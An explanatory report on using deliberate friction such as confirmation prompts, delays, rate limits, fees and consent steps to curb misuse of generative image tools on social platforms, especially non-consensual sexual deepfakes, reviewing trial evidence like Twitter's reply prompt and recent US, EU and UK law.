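# Deliberate friction as a control on misuse of generative features in social platforms

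## What deliberate friction is and where it can be placed

Deliberate friction is any design measure that adds effort, time or a moment of thought to an action while leaving the action possible. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) defines it as design choices that intentionally slow user interactions. Probably the best-known example is the CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that checks whether a website's visitor is human. Most interfaces are designed to minimise friction, because platforms earn money from quick and frequent use and designers have long treated an extra click as a fault. Researchers who study abuse and misinformation have come to think that some extra clicks are useful.

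Social platforms now build AI tools for making or editing text, images and video into their own apps. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 popular platforms in 2025 and found such tools on 17 of them. Some users use these tools to harm other people. The most serious result is non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, meaning AI-generated sexualised depictions of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. Friction is one proposed control, and it appeals because a platform can make misuse harder without removing the feature for everyone else.

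### What friction is not

A block is a refusal or technical limit that makes an action impossible on a given feature. For example, an image tool may refuse to undress the person in a photo. A user who still wants the picture then has to trick the tool or go elsewhere, whereas a user who meets friction only has to persist.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) uses the legal terms *ex ante* and *ex post* for moderation before and after a post goes up. Friction on posting is *ex ante*, while removal is *ex post*, so other people may see and copy a post before it disappears. If the post contains a generated image, the maker may still have the file after the post is removed.

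When a platform hides a post, the post stays up but fewer people see it. Medium, for instance, keeps fully AI-generated articles out of its algorithmic recommendations. Hiding a post does not make it harder to publish.

The boundaries of friction are not always clear. Reddit's "quarantine" puts obstacles at the entrance to a community, and *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) treats it as friction because visitors can still go in. However, this friction applies to reading and does not directly affect the people who write. In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) distinguish protective friction from "sludge" (excessive hassle, such as needless form-filling) and "dark patterns" (designs that steer or deceive people into choices they did not intend). They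 define protective friction as overt, intended and non-commercial. Charging for a feature in response to abuse is overt and intended, but hard to call non-commercial.

### Six kinds

A confirmation prompt is a screen where the user chooses to continue, change or cancel an action before the platform carries it out. Instagram's anti-bullying prompt reads "Are you sure you want to post this?" and allows all three choices.

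A warning states a rule, a harm or a consequence, and may let the user choose whether to continue. Pornhub, for example, warns people who search for non-consensual deepfakes that such material may be illegal.

A delay is a compulsory wait before an action takes effect or before the user can repeat it. Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the sender presses "send". Frischmann and Benesch, in *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, give the example of a pause before a social media post appears. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) sets out the usual argument for delays, which is that people in a "hot state" do things they would not do once they had cooled off.

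A rate limit caps how often a user can do something in a given time. Free trials of online tools often have one, such as ten searches a day. WhatsApp has a similar rule that a user can forward a message to at most five contacts at once. This caps the reach of a single action, but the sender can forward the message again.

An access condition is something the user must supply before using a feature, such as payment or proof of identity or age. For example, a video service may ask for a bank card before the first film. The condition blocks anyone who cannot or will not meet it. Once a user has met it, it may add no effort to later requests, unlike a prompt that appears each time.

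A consent step requires the person depicted to agree before anyone uses their likeness, as when a photographer asks a model to sign a release form. Users can get through a delay or a prompt on their own, but a consent step lets another person block the use by refusing. Checking consent at scale is hard. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a finding under Canada's private-sector privacy law, that verification might be impractical on a general-purpose platform, but did not accept that as an excuse for having no process.

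### One request, step by step

When a user taps a button to edit a stranger's holiday photo with AI, the platform can know who the user is, how old the account is, whether its earlier posts broke the rules, and whether the two people follow each other. It knows almost nothing about what the user wants to do with the picture. Friction at this point should therefore be a kind that doesn't depend on knowing the user's intent: an access condition, a consent step, or a standing warning about editing other people's photos. Where the platform places the button also affects friction. TikTok's *Introducing AI Alive* (2025) describes a photo-to-video tool that starts from a picture in the user's own album, so someone who wanted to animate a stranger's photo would first have to save a copy.

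The instruction the user then types is the first direct evidence of intent. It is sometimes enough to judge the request, but often isn't, because people can word an abusive request innocently and because the same edit may be a joke between friends or an attack on a stranger. Friction at the text box could be a warning or a demand for more effort. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built a chatbot that accepted only prompts of at least 20 words, one of six designs they tried on 24 people. They were trying to reduce over-reliance on AI, and a long prompt doesn't show good intentions. However, the places they identified for friction in an exchange with a model also apply to misuse: the designer can ask more of the user, restrict access to the result, or change what the system returns.

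Next the platform checks the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a current standalone tool in which a language model screens the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model then examines the text and any input images, and the safeguards consider them together to catch malicious edits that neither would reveal alone. These checks are all blocks, but a platform could refuse the clear cases of misuse and send the doubtful ones to a confirmation prompt, such as one asking whether the person in the photo has agreed to the edit.

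While the model generates, the platform can lengthen the wait or count the request against a rate limit. It learns nothing new from a single request at this stage, but it learns a good deal from a series, such as when a user rewords a refused instruction nine times, always with the same photo. Chen and Gero dropped their long-delay designs because a lockout seemed out of proportion to a short chat exchange and risked feeling punitive. They acknowledge that such delays may suit cases where the aim is to discourage use, and misuse is such a case.

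The output check follows. The platform can now judge whether the finished image is sexual or violent, which it could only guess at before. OpenAI and TikTok both run this check before the user sees anything. It works well but misses some images. When OpenAI tested the stack on prompts written to provoke forbidden images, about 1.1% of them still produced one that would have reached the user with the better-scoring of its two new models. No classifier can determine from the image alone whether the person shown agreed to it. Friction here might mean blurring the result so that it takes some effort to uncover (Chen and Gero made users hold down four keys at once to read a reply). This seems a weak place to use friction against abuse, since the image already exists and the user is presumably keen to see it.

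Finally, friction can be placed where the user posts the result. The platform can now see the caption, the audience and the thread, and an image that looked harmless in private may turn out to be part of a pile-on. A confirmation prompt fits well here, but few platforms describe doing anything extra at this step. Gao and colleagues found two, LinkedIn and TikTok, that claimed an additional safety check when a user shares the output of a built-in tool. Some features have no separate posting step because the tool publishes its output directly.

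### Friction for everyone, or only when a trigger fires

Universal friction applies to every user who attempts an action. Twitter tried this, with limited success, when it replaced the one-tap retweet with a version that required a comment. Triggered friction appears only when a rule or classifier flags an action as risky.

Universal friction needs no classifier and so avoids classification errors, but most of the people it slows down are doing nothing wrong. Jahn and colleagues simulated a network in which users re-share posts from their feeds and friction stops some of those shares regardless of quality. Friction reduced the number of posts but did not change their average quality. Quality rose only when the simulated users also learned something from the prompt. If every user who met the prompt learned from it, stopping one attempted share in ten raised average quality by more than a third.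 Average quality is an odd measure for abuse, because someone who receives ten abusive edits instead of twenty is better off even if harmless edits have also halved. But losing half of the harmless edits is still a loss for the platform.

Twitter's reply prompt, which Katsaros and colleagues studied, is the clearest example of triggered friction. A language model fine-tuned on human-labelled tweets scored each English reply to another user for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. If the score reached a preset threshold, the author saw the draft again with buttons to send, edit or delete it. Nobody got more than two prompts a day. Before launch, outside annotators reviewed 1,929 replies that the trigger had selected, and a majority judged 95% of them toxic, so false alarms were rare. That figure doesn't measure how many offensive replies scored below the threshold. A lower threshold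 would catch more of them but cause more false alarms. Designing a trigger for image edits is harder because the most important fact, consent, is often missing from the data.

### How to read the evidence

Twitter enrolled 219,052 users in a trial over six weeks in early 2021, each at their first qualifying reply, and assigned half at random to see prompts and the other half never to see them. With groups that large, other differences between them should be tiny, so the prompt is the likely cause of any gap in behaviour. The prompted group sent 0.40 fewer offensive replies per user, with a standard error of 0.07, so the true reduction is probably between about 0.26 and 0.54. A trial like this doesn't measure what people did on other platforms. The classifier that triggered the prompt also counted the offensive replies, so a user who disguised an insult well enough may have been counted as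 having improved.

Platforms often change a feature for everyone at once, which rules out a trial. A difference-in-differences comparison instead uses a second group to which the change did not apply. Suppose platform A starts charging for image edits, and abusive images there drop from 100 a day to 60. On platform B, which changed nothing, they drop from 100 to 80 over the same weeks, perhaps because a craze has passed. The method subtracts B's fall of 20 from A's fall of 40 and attributes the remaining 20 to the charge. This works only if abuse on A would have fallen by as much as it did on B had there been no charge. Displacement, the movement of abuse to another place, tool or time, can make the estimate wrong. If 10 of B's 80 images came from people whom the charge drove off A, B would have fallen to 70 without them. The charge then cut A's total by 10, not 20, and did not reduce the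 combined total for the two platforms.

A before-and-after comparison has no control group, so its result can include the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the measures it took in early 2026 had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", the chatbot built into X, by about half. The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had halved. The measures also combined a payment requirement with blocks and account suspensions, so even a reliable figure would show little about the effect of friction.

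### Changed minds and the fall in abuse

The share of prompts that lead users to cancel or revise a post is easy to collect, but it overstates the effect of friction. In the Twitter trial, users cancelled 9% of prompted replies and revised another 22%, a total of 31%, but offensive replies fell by only 6.4%, from 6.20 per user to 5.80.

Part of the gap arises because most revisions did not make the reply less offensive. The researchers hand-labelled 100 edited replies and found 37% less offensive than the draft, 60% just as offensive and 3% more offensive. In 23%, the user had changed nothing of substance, and in 18% had only disguised a swear word, for example by replacing letters with asterisks. So about 8% of prompted replies were revised to be less offensive, and roughly 17% were either improved in this way or cancelled.

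The rest depends on how many offensive replies the prompts reach. Users in the control group wrote about 6.2 offensive replies each, but only about 2.1 that qualified for a prompt, so around two thirds of the offensive replies would never have triggered one. The limit of two prompts a day probably explains some of that difference.

Users in the prompted group wrote about 1.94 qualifying replies each and cancelled or toned down 17% of them, or 0.33 replies per user. They also wrote 0.12 fewer qualifying replies each than the control group, apparently because earlier prompts had made some of them more careful. Together, these reductions add up to roughly 0.45 replies per user, or about 7% of 6.2, close to the 0.40 that the trial measured.

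The 6.4% figure applies only to people in the trial, all of whom had written at least one qualifying reply. Original posts and replies in other languages never triggered the prompt. As a share of all abuse on Twitter, the fall was presumably smaller.

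## Three views of what friction can do

People who write about friction disagree about what it is supposed to achieve, and the answer determines whether a 6% fall in offensive replies is worth an extra screen. Some see friction as an easy way to prevent much casual abuse. Others think serious harms need blocks, and suspect that platforms offer friction so they can keep a dangerous feature running. A third group worries mainly about the lawful users who have to click through the extra screens. A person can hold more than one of these views, for instance by wanting a prompt for insults and a block for sexual images.

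### Small obstacles prevent casual abuse

The researchers who ran the Twitter trial based their prompt on the idea that people about to post something harmful might think better of it if they had a chance to "pause and reconsider". *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* makes the same point about design more generally, arguing that "too much ease can escalate issues of self-control or impulsive behavior". Amazon's one-click button, for example, removes the moment in which a shopper might change their mind.

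This sort of friction helps people who, in the paper's words, have "clear goals and concrete motivation to change", such as someone who will be ashamed of an insult the next day. A man who wants a nude picture of a colleague doesn't want to be stopped, so to deter him, friction has to make getting the picture harder or riskier.

Situational crime prevention, a theory the British criminologist Ronald Clarke developed around 1980, holds that many crimes depend on an easy opportunity, so changing the situation can prevent them even if the offender stays the same. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, sorted its techniques into five groups: raising the effort, raising the risk, reducing the reward, reducing provocation and removing excuses. Most kinds of friction fit one of these groups. A delay or a rate limit raises the effort, proof of identity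 raises the risk, and a warning removes the excuse of not having known the rule.

Motorcycle theft in West Germany is a favourite example in this literature. From 1980, police could fine riders on the spot for not wearing a helmet. People who stole a motorcycle on impulse rarely had a helmet with them, so they now stood out. Thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose by about 6,000 over the same years, so displacement to cars offset at most about a sixteenth of the fall. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures and found displacement in 26% of their observations. In about as many, crime had also fallen nearby.

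The comparison with motorcycle theft probably overstates how well friction works on social platforms. A thief riding without a helmet risked being stopped by police, while a user who clicks past a prompt may risk nothing. Someone deterred from using one image tool can also find another more easily than a thief could find another motorcycle.

Supporters can argue more directly from generative features. In July 2026 Meta withdrew a tool that made AI images from the content of public Instagram accounts. Tutor (2026), in *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*, points out that anyone could already save a stranger's photo and upload it to an image generator, and that Meta's tool only "reduced the friction". If removing a few steps makes abuse more common, restoring them should make it rarer. This doesn't quite follow, because people who have learned that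 they can make such images may now go to more trouble to do so. Tutor, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants guardrails that go beyond added friction and include data privacy protections.

Supporters also think friction restricts speech only lightly, because everyone can still post. Frischmann and Benesch argue that US governments could even require some kinds of friction under the rule that lets them regulate the time, place and manner of speech, as a city does when it bans loudspeakers at night. A small amount of friction may be enough. In the simulation by Jahn and colleagues, average quality fell again when friction stopped far more than one in ten attempted shares, because users who had learned from a prompt couldn't act on what they had learned.

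### Serious harms need blocks

Advocates for victims focus on the person pictured. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett examined how seven large platforms handle reports of non-consensual intimate images, and found that most keep a reported image visible instead of presuming it should come down. Making the image takes the abuser little or no effort, while the victim has to find it, look at it again, work out which form to use and wait. Harlan and colleagues want the industry to treat these images as a "serious, foreseeable harm that platforms have the responsibility and power to prevent".

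An effect that seems respectable for insults is much less impressive for requests to undress someone. If a prompt made one user in ten abandon such a request, the other nine would still get their pictures. *The Girls are Online*, a brief from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), notes that abuse can do irreversible harm even when a platform later removes the image.

A warning that an edit will hurt the person shown gives users no reason to stop if they want to humiliate that person. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the EU's recent AI amendments through parliament, welcomed an "outright ban" on nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, he described their purpose as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" real people, overwhelmingly women.

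Critics of paid access add that a fee lets a company claim it has acted while anyone with a bank card can keep using the feature. techUK's *Grok nudification and addressing online harms to women and girls* recounts that X drew condemnation for initially limiting Grok's undressing function to paying subscribers, and Downing Street objected that this made unlawful images a "premium service". A fee also gives the company income from the feature people are complaining about.

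Blocks let some forbidden images through, as they did in OpenAI's tests, so friction may still be useful as a second safeguard. Advocates for victims object to friction only when it replaces a block and the harm is grave. FOSI, for example, recommends age checks for features such as live chat and direct messages.

### What the law requires

For sexual images of real people, European lawmakers have largely sided with the advocates of blocks. US federal law concentrates on publication instead.

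The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an adult without consent if the publisher intends harm or causes it, and it covers AI-generated images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to make reasonable efforts to remove such an image, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a notice. Harlan and colleagues criticise the act because it doesn't criminalise making the image and leaves unclear what it requires of AI companies that build the tools but don't host users' content. Every US state also has a law on distributing intimate images, according to FOSI. For images of adults, the federal act doesn't require a block or a warning in front of an image generator, and adding a warning doesn't help a platform meet the 48-hour duty.

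The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further, adding a ban to the AI Act that has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. Companies may not offer a system intended to make such material, such as a nudification app. They also may not offer a general system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without significant technical modification, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. An image tool inside a social app would normally count as a general system. The ban falls mainly on companies because the AI Act doesn't treat a person using a tool for personal purposes as a "deployer".

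A warning alone would almost certainly not be an adequate safeguard under the regulation, since a user who clicks through it gets the image every time, and better safeguards are already in common use. The regulation's recitals, which explain how to read it, give examples of safeguards that include training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting usage and detecting abuse. Warnings are not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, and a safeguard can be adequate if it matches the state of the art and "sufficiently" reduces the likelihood of the forbidden output. A platform could therefore reasonably count a rate limit or an identity check as one part of a larger set of safeguards.

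The recitals do call for one kind of friction, a consent step. A tool meant to make intimate images needs to enable the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person depicted. A box for the uploader to tick would hardly satisfy this requirement.

The ban also excludes much of what people call undressing. It doesn't apply to realistic pictures that keep the intimate parts covered, so an edit that puts a colleague in a bikini normally doesn't breach it. Other laws may apply to that edit, but this ban lets the platform block it, add friction or do nothing. Platforms probably have the most freedom to use friction on edits like this.

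The maximum fine is €35 million (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Enforcement is at an early stage. The European Commission's advice on what counts as adequate may still change, because it is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

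The law in England and Wales applies to individuals as well as suppliers. It is an offence to create a fake intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The law firm Kangs Solicitors stresses that the request alone is enough, even if nobody produces the image. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* then made it an offence, in force since 29 June 2026, to make or supply a tool for generating such images, with up to three years in prison. This offence depends on whether a reasonable person would think the supplier offered the tool for that use, which leaves some doubt about general-purpose image editors.

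A supplier has a defence if it can prove it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. A company that had only warned its users would have to argue that a filter was not a reasonable step, and a large platform would struggle to make that argument. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), the act also provides for removal within 48 hours and measures against re-uploading, and prepares to bring AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

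Warnings are useful alongside a block because requesting an image that undresses someone can itself be an offence. A platform that refuses the request can also tell the user that making it may have been a crime.

### Friction burdens lawful users

In *Sludge*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2021) accepts that an "are you sure?" question can save someone from a rash mistake. But he wants institutions to carry out "sludge audits", in which they measure the burdens their obstacles impose and remove the obstacles they can't justify. Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, argue that such burdens fall hardest on people with little money, education or spare time. An identity check or a fee that a professional designer barely notices could easily keep a teenager or a small charity from using the same image tool.

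The most uncomfortable evidence for this view comes from research on censorship. In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts argues that the Chinese government controls online information largely through friction, such as slow pages, reordered search results and sites that open only with special software. Determined readers get through, but most people don't bother. Supporters of friction rely on the same mechanism, which deters lawful curiosity as well as abuse. A platform that showed a prompt before every edit of a politician's photo would probably see less abuse but also less satire, even though it hadn't banned satire.

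US courts have long recognised that friction can restrict speech without banning it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices thought the card "almost certain to have a deterrent effect". In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the court called the difference between burdening speech and banning it "but a matter of degree". These rulings bind governments, so platforms remain free to add prompts voluntarily. Governments can also still impose some burdens. In 2025, the court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

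A law requiring friction is easiest to defend as a time, place and manner rule if it applies regardless of what people say. That favours universal friction, but universal friction also slows the largest number of innocent users. Triggered friction applies only to particular subjects, so it is harder to defend legally, and it also catches lawful work on those subjects. EU lawmakers mention virtual clothes-fitting and medical simulations as legitimate uses of image tools, and a crude trigger for nudity would interrupt both.

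Some people who work with victims share the concern about lawful speech. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the US helpline for intimate image abuse, has criticised the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The group objects that the Act lacks safeguards against false complaints and leaves people with no recourse when a platform removes lawful content in good faith. That criticism concerns removal, but a prompt with a poorly chosen trigger would raise a milder version of the same problem.

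The best reply is that abuse suppresses speech too. FOSI cites a study of more than 600 women in 119 countries in which 41% said they censored themselves online to avoid harassment. EU lawmakers also defend their ban as a justified interference with free expression, because it covers only realistic sexual depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. The objection about lawful speech seems weak against a ban that narrow, but it is much stronger against friction on parody, political images and ordinary retouching, where most users are probably doing nothing wrong.

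People who want friction to be rare and narrow also want evidence before platforms use it more widely. Jahn and colleagues, who broadly favour friction, complain that outside researchers can't study its results because platforms disclose too little about how they test and introduce it.

### Four factual questions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many people's jokes it is acceptable to interrupt in order to prevent one attack. But much of the disagreement would probably shrink if people knew more about how abusers and other users behave.

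**How much abuse is impulsive?** Some known abusers are very persistent. The first person prosecuted under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act had made more than 700 explicit AI images of real women and sent them to the women's employers, according to FOSI. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, from the UK's National Police Chiefs' Council, mentions one creator who had posted over 1,800 videos. Such cases attract attention because they are extreme, so they don't show what share of abusers act on impulse.

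The answer also depends on whether one counts people or images. Suppose 90 casual abusers make one image each and ten determined abusers make 100 each. Friction that stopped all of the casual abusers and none of the determined ones would stop 90% of the abusers but only about 8% of the images. It might still spare 90 victims, if each casual abuser had picked a different person.

**Results from posting may not carry over to generating.** Someone about to send an angry reply has an audience and may calm down. A person generating a picture in private may be curious or aroused rather than angry, and has no audience yet to be embarrassed in front of, so a prompt to reconsider that works by cooling tempers could do very little. But someone who is only idly curious may give up at the first obstacle.

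**Who has to make the effort?** Counting only the time that friction takes from lawful users leaves out the people depicted in the images. When Meta launched its Instagram tool, it included public accounts by default and, as Tutor describes, made people go through several settings to opt out. This made generating an image easy but left the work to the people depicted. Shifting some of that work to the users generating images would look to them like new friction, even if the total effort fell.

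Users who are blocked or discouraged on one platform can easily find nudification tools elsewhere. Puglielli and Craanen (2025, cited in Harlan and colleagues) searched for them on Google, Yahoo and Bing and found at least one within the first 20 results of every search. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after its ban on AI nudification took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

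Easy access to other tools doesn't prove that people switch to them. Someone who leaves a social app no longer has the victim's photo, the editing tool and an audience in one place. A refusal may also give people more reason to leave than a nuisance does. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, millions of users got software to evade the block and then used it to join other blocked sites. Those users wanted to get back to their friends and photos, but someone who is only playing with an image button may not care enough to look for another tool.

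## Do prompts before posting reduce abusive posts?

Prompts before posting reduce abusive posts a little, at least when the abuse is an insult written in English. The best evidence is still a trial that Katsaros and colleagues ran on Twitter (now X) in 2021. Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Pinterest and TikTok introduced similar prompts around the same time, but no platform appears to have published a comparable trial since. Researchers have also tested related measures, such as showing people the rules before they join in, and the results give some idea of why prompts work.

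### What changed on Twitter

Users in the six-week trial sent 69% of the prompted replies as written, but the prompted group still sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. Prompted users sent slightly more replies overall (201.47 each, against 198.79 for control users), though the difference could easily be chance. Katsaros and colleagues conclude that a prompt can reduce offensive replies without silencing people. Their figures do make a large chilling effect unlikely, since the true change is probably between a loss of two replies per user and a gain of eight. But a small chilling effect would be too small to detect in the totals, as prompted users cancelled only about 0.17 replies each, less than a thousandth of what they sent.

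The figures on deleted tweets have the same problem. The researchers expected prompted users to delete fewer tweets later, because the prompt should have caught some that they would have regretted, but both groups deleted about 18 each. This is weak evidence for or against the theory that prompts catch people in a "hot state", because a few regretted insults would hardly show among so many deletions.

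Answers to prompted replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9%) than answers to equivalent replies in the control group (3.1%). Perhaps people responded less offensively because prompted users had softened their replies. Or perhaps prompted users had cancelled the replies most likely to start a fight, which would lower the figure even if nobody had softened a reply.

### Where the fall came from

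Counting only the revisions that left a reply inoffensive gives a closer estimate of the sources of the fall of 0.40 replies per user. This calculation, which is not in the paper, starts from the replies that qualified for a prompt. Prompted users composed an average of 1.94 such replies, and control users 2.06.

| Source of the fall | Offensive replies per user |
|---|---|
| Cancelled at the prompt (9% of 1.94) | 0.17 |
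| Revised to be inoffensive (7% of 1.94) | 0.14 |
| Never composed (2.06 minus 1.94) | 0.12 |
| Sum of the three | 0.43 |
| Fall measured in the trial | 0.40 |

The 7% is based on the judgments of outside annotators, who read 1,113 of the revised replies and found 34% of them inoffensive. The 34% suits this calculation better than the 37% of revisions that the researchers found less offensive than the drafts, because a reply can be milder than its draft and still be offensive, and the trial counted every reply that stayed above the classifier's threshold.

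About 0.31 of the fall therefore happened at the prompt itself. The other 0.12 came from people becoming more careful, but that care doesn't seem to have extended much beyond the kind of reply that triggers a prompt. By subtraction, both groups sent a little over four offensive replies each that didn't qualify for a prompt. If prompts had made people more polite in general, the prompted group should have sent noticeably fewer.

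### Repeated prompts and frequent offenders

Users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt, and the rate fell with each later prompt. About half of all prompts were first prompts and the overall cancellation rate was 9%, so later prompts must have averaged roughly 7%. Users also became more likely to send the reply unchanged.

Users may have become habituated to the prompts, or they may have begun to catch themselves earlier, so that the replies that still triggered a prompt were the ones they meant to send. The trial can't separate these explanations. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing a prompt's wording and design from time to time to keep it effective. Six weeks is also too short to show how people respond to a prompt after two years of seeing it.

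Frequent offenders, those who went on to see five or more prompts, cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt, the same rate as people who saw only one. The researchers had expected frequent offenders to be harder to influence. Many of them are probably rude by habit rather than determined to abuse, and sometimes stop when given the chance. Still, they all went on to write at least four more offensive replies.

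In the control group, fewer than 9% of users composed five or more qualifying replies, but they accounted for about a third of all such replies. The prompt reduced the number of such users by 12.9%, from 9,450 to 8,232. The paper's table supports this figure, although its discussion gives the reduction as 20%.

The gap between the two groups was 4.3% for people who composed at least two qualifying replies, and it widened steadily up to five. A small effect at each step is enough to produce this pattern, even if the prompt doesn't get stronger with use. Among people who had reached a given number of qualifying replies, prompted users were between about 2% and 4% less likely than control users to compose another. These reductions add up for people who offend often. Qualifying replies after a user's fifth fell from 29,803 to 23,033, about half of the total drop in qualifying replies composed.

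Twitter funded the research and employed all three researchers at the time. They still reported unfavorable results, such as no change in deletions, and the paper passed peer review for a 2022 conference. In its announcement, Twitter described the results as "a broader and sustained change in user behavior", which is a strong claim after six weeks.

The trial also compared only one prompt with no prompt, so it can't show whether people responded to the pause, to the chance to reread their words, or to learning that Twitter considered them offensive. A prompt with a neutral question might have worked just as well or had no effect.

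### Showing people the rules first

Rules shown before people take part remind them what is acceptable, but don't interrupt them just before they post. If prompts work by reminding people, showing the rules alone should also reduce abuse.

The best-known trial took place on r/science, a Reddit community that had 13.5 million subscribers at the time. Over 29 days, Matias and the moderators pinned the rules to the top of some of 2,190 discussions (Matias, 2016, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*). The moderators arranged not to know which discussions had the rules. In the month before the trial, they had removed about 52% of comments by newcomers.

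Pinning the rules made a newcomer's comment 8 percentage points more likely to comply. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70%, so the total number of bad comments may have gone up. For example, if newcomers would have posted 100 comments without the pinned rules, 52 of them against the rules, they would post 170 with the rules pinned. If 44% of those broke the rules, moderators would have about 75 to remove instead of 52. This is good for a community that wants more people to take part, but not necessarily for the people the comments attack.

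Matias's software could record only people who commented, so he can't tell whether the rules changed how people wrote or who decided to comment. The trial also counted removals for any reason, not just harassment.

A trial on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, gave more confusing results. In *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, Kim, McDonald and colleagues (2022) studied discussion groups that grew out of popular neighbourhood posts. In randomly selected groups, new members saw a page with four short guidelines before entering. Members reported 0.33% of comments in these groups, compared with 0.72% in groups without them.

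The comments themselves, however, were no more civil in the groups with guidelines. Students labelled 2,000 comments and found no significant difference in incivility (15.9% with guidelines and 14.3% without). Slightly fewer comments counted as civil with guidelines (53.8% against 58.8%), but this difference may also be due to chance, because the test treated each comment as independent although Nextdoor had randomised whole groups.

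Perhaps the guidelines made members less inclined to report each other. Reports were also so rare that a few quarrels could affect the rates. If the two kinds of group produced equal numbers of comments, the rates correspond to roughly 43 and 94 reported comments. Elsewhere, the paper gives a report rate of 0.2% for comments in the new groups, which doesn't fit either figure. Only 4.1% of the popular posts became groups, and most of those had fairly civil conversations to begin with.

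General reminders did no better in a simulated news feed. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, assigned 4,081 people to see one of seven messages, or none, as they entered the feed. The messages included appeals to empathy, reputation and what other people approve of, and one tried to cool negative emotions. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content. Someone who reads such a message on arrival may have forgotten it by the time a post annoys them, whereas Twitter's prompt appeared next to the insult.

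### Hiding abuse without telling the author

A useful comparison with friction is hiding an offensive post from other users without telling its author. If people are rude partly because they see others being rude, hiding the rudeness should improve behaviour without any prompt.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials of this idea on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the first, which began in 2022, Nextdoor hid comments that a neighbour had reported and that a model predicted moderators would remove. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, largely because many people had read the comments before anyone reported them.

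The second trial began in November 2023 and solved this problem by scoring posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. But users didn't significantly change how often they visited or how much they read or wrote in either trial, and they didn't reduce the amount of offensive content they wrote.

Grüning and Katsaros think the missing factor is information. They point to an earlier study of Facebook in which users posted fewer offensive comments after Facebook removed one of their comments and told them so, but not after it hid one without telling them. On this view, Twitter's prompt worked partly because it told people that their reply might be offensive.

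The explanation is plausible, but the Nextdoor trials are weaker evidence for it than their size suggests. Twitter enrolled only people who had just written something offensive, while Nextdoor enrolled ordinary users, most of whom never write anything offensive. In the second Nextdoor trial, users wrote about 0.002 offensive comments each over 60 days, or around 100 in each group of 50,000 people. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect changes as small as 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments, that is roughly half the average number per user, so they would have missed a 6% fall like Twitter's.

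Telling people afterwards that they have done wrong is not always enough. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed as toxic to talk about it with an AI chatbot. About 12% responded, and 893 people took part, including a control group that had no conversation. Many participants talked in good faith. About a fifth reflected on their behaviour to some degree, and some expressed remorse.

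Over the following month, none of the chatbots produced a significant change in toxic behaviour. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed an effect as small as Twitter's. People with a more hostile history were also less likely to have a constructive conversation, so the chatbots may have mainly reached people who would have behaved better anyway. Either way, expressing regret is a poor predictor of what someone will post later, and clicking "edit" probably is too.

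### Newer trials at the moment of writing

The largest recent trial of friction during drafting comes from Reddit. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a feature that checks a post against a community's rules while the user is still writing it. Moderators write the rules, which can be as simple as requiring a title to end with a question mark. If the draft breaks a rule, the feature may warn the user or block the post until they change it.

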